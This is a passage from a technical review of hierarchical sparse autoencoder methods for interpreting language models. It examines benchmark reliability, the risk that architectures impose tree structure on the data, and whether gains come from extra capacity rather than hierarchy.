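The trees in SynthSAEBench determine only when features fire, and the feature directions are random. The benchmark can therefore show whether a method handles nested firing, but a method gains nothing on it from assumptions about the geometry of parents and children, such as the H-SAE's assumption that siblings share a small subspace.

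The data also suits Matryoshka SAEs particularly well. Their prefixes had 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, and the first three sizes equal the numbers of roots, children and grandchildren. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also gave the roots the highest firing rates, their children the next highest, and so on, with the features outside the trees firing least often. An SAE with 4,096 latents that learned the most frequent features would cover the top three levels and about a sixth of the bottom one, but no features outside the trees.

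Matryoshka SAEs kept their lead when the researchers used deeper trees, with two children per feature and six levels below the root. This makes it less likely that the matching numbers explain the result, although there were still 128 roots. We can't yet tell whether Matryoshka SAEs did well because the features were nested or because the broad features were also the frequent ones. Separating the two would require a test with the same firing rates but no trees. The earlier experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, which had unequal firing rates but no trees, suggests that frequency alone doesn't help, because Matryoshka SAEs did no better there than BatchTopK or JumpReLU. But all three failed on that crowded data, so this is weak evidence.

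### How reliable the benchmarks are

Most of these comparisons on real language models use SAEBench, a collection of tests that measure SAE quality indirectly. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six of these tests and found serious faults in two.

One of the two, spurious correlation removal, starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as a set in which every doctor is male. It measures how much of the bias disappears when the researcher switches off the latents most associated with gender. The other, targeted probe perturbation, checks whether switching off the latents for one profession damages only that profession's probe. With 500 latents switched off, both scores fell as training went on, as though training made an SAE worse. Chanin also tested a perfect SAE for SynthSAEBench, built from the true features. On spurious correlation removal, it scored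 below 11 of the 35 SAEs he had trained.

He then repeated each test five times on a single SAE with different random seeds. From the spread, he calculated how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be meaningful. This threshold is 0.031 for spurious correlation removal at its usual setting, and 0.016 for automated interpretability, in which one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict when the latent will fire. The best test, a set of 113 classification tasks, requires a difference of only 0.004 to 0.008.

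These thresholds come from one SAE and don't account for differences between training runs, so they are a rough guide for other studies. By that guide, several differences between the feature forest and its baseline are too small to interpret. At 16,384 latents, for example, the forest scored 0.014 lower on spurious correlation removal and 0.008 higher on automated interpretability. Luo and colleagues are therefore right to call the two comparable on these measures, and neither result is evidence for or against the hierarchy.

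Similar SAEs are even harder to tell apart. Chanin trained Matryoshka SAEs with one, two, three or four prefixes, training each version three times. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the four versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other measures, a different version scored best in each of the three runs. A ranking based on one run per version could easily be a result of the random seeds.

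Some tests also don't evaluate the SAE's decoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a trained SAE, so that each latent fired as before but wrote the direction of another latent chosen at random. The SAE's scores on automated interpretability and on the classification tasks hardly changed. A good score on these tests is evidence about when latents fire, but not about whether a child's direction is its parent's plus a refinement.

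He left out the absorption test because it diagnoses one specific failure rather than measuring overall quality. The omission matters because lower absorption is the most consistent benefit that researchers report for hierarchical methods. The forest's gain of 0.078 is large compared with the noise in most of the other tests. Studies by different groups, with different designs, also report lower absorption for Matryoshka SAEs, H-SAEs, feature forests and Tree SAEs, but small differences in absorption between these designs deserve little weight.

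### Trees by construction

A method built to find trees will produce trees whatever the data contains. In an H-SAE, every top-level latent has 16 or 64 children because the architecture fixes that number. The feature forest leaves a fixed 20% of latents unlinked, so it would find parents for the other 80% even if all the features were independent. In a Tree SAE, children fire only with their parents because a rule turns them off otherwise. If a link is wrong, the rule turns the child off in cases where it should fire, which also removes the evidence that the link is wrong.

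Links can therefore be evidence of nesting only if they are good ones. Luo and colleagues compared their forest's links with links added afterwards to separately trained SAEs. They gave a language model examples of what each parent and child respond to, and had it rate whether the two formed a valid hierarchy. It rated the forest's links as valid more often. The forest also did better on three statistical measures of whether parents and children fire together. The language model's ratings are more useful evidence, because the forest's training directly encourages linked latents to fire together.

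The H-SAE that Muchane and colleagues trained on unwhitened output vectors failed, which shows that sensible families of latents depend on the data as well as the design. This doesn't establish that the families are nested, since the latents for marriage and divorce would look just as sensible if the two were only related topics.

Researchers could use SynthSAEBench to test directly for false links. They could train a feature forest or a Tree SAE on it, count how many links match the true trees, and then repeat the experiment with the same features firing independently. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results can't be used to measure false links, because the five architectures they tested don't record parents. To include features that belong to no tree, researchers would also need to make some of those features frequent enough for the SAE to learn.

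### Hierarchy or extra capacity

Hierarchical methods often differ from their flat baselines in size as well as structure, and a larger SAE usually reconstructs better whatever its structure. The H-SAE is the clearest case, with about 8,000 top-level latents and 64 sublatents for each, or more than 500,000 sublatents in total. The flat SAE it matched has about 32,000 latents and less than half as many weights. The H-SAE can also have up to 64 latents and sublatents active at once, compared with 32 latents in the flat SAE.

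Most of the improvement in reconstruction could therefore come from capacity. The H-SAE saves computation by evaluating only the small autoencoders whose top-level latent is active, but Switch SAEs, an earlier design, use similar routing without distinguishing broad from narrow latents. One could separate the effect of capacity from that of hierarchy by training an H-SAE in which each top-level latent activates the small autoencoder of another, randomly chosen latent, with a new random choice for each activation. The number of weights and active units would stay the same, but no sublatent would have a stable parent. A flat SAE with an L0 of 64 would be a simpler but less complete comparison.

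The H-SAE's lower absorption could come from nesting or from lower sparsity, and the comparison can't distinguish the two. Flat SAEs absorb less when they are less sparse, and the sublatents effectively make the H-SAE less sparse. Capacity is a less obvious explanation, because flat SAEs absorb more as they grow.

The other comparisons control for size much better. Each SAE in the feature forest has the same number of latents as its baseline and about the same L0 and explained variance, yet the larger ones have less absorption. On SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs had the same number of latents as the others, but identified features best and reconstructed poorly, which is the opposite of what extra capacity would produce. These gains most likely come from requiring broad latents to be useful on their own. This is a weaker assumption than a tree, because it doesn't specify which narrow feature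 belongs to which broad one.

The Tree SAE's better reconstruction is harder to explain, because it has no more latents than the methods it was compared with, and its firing rule restricts when those latents can be active. The rule may make the encoder more flexible, since a child latent fires only when both its own condition and its parent's hold, while an ordinary latent has just one threshold. If so, the gain would come from the encoder, as it does in matching pursuit, and wouldn't depend on the features being nested.
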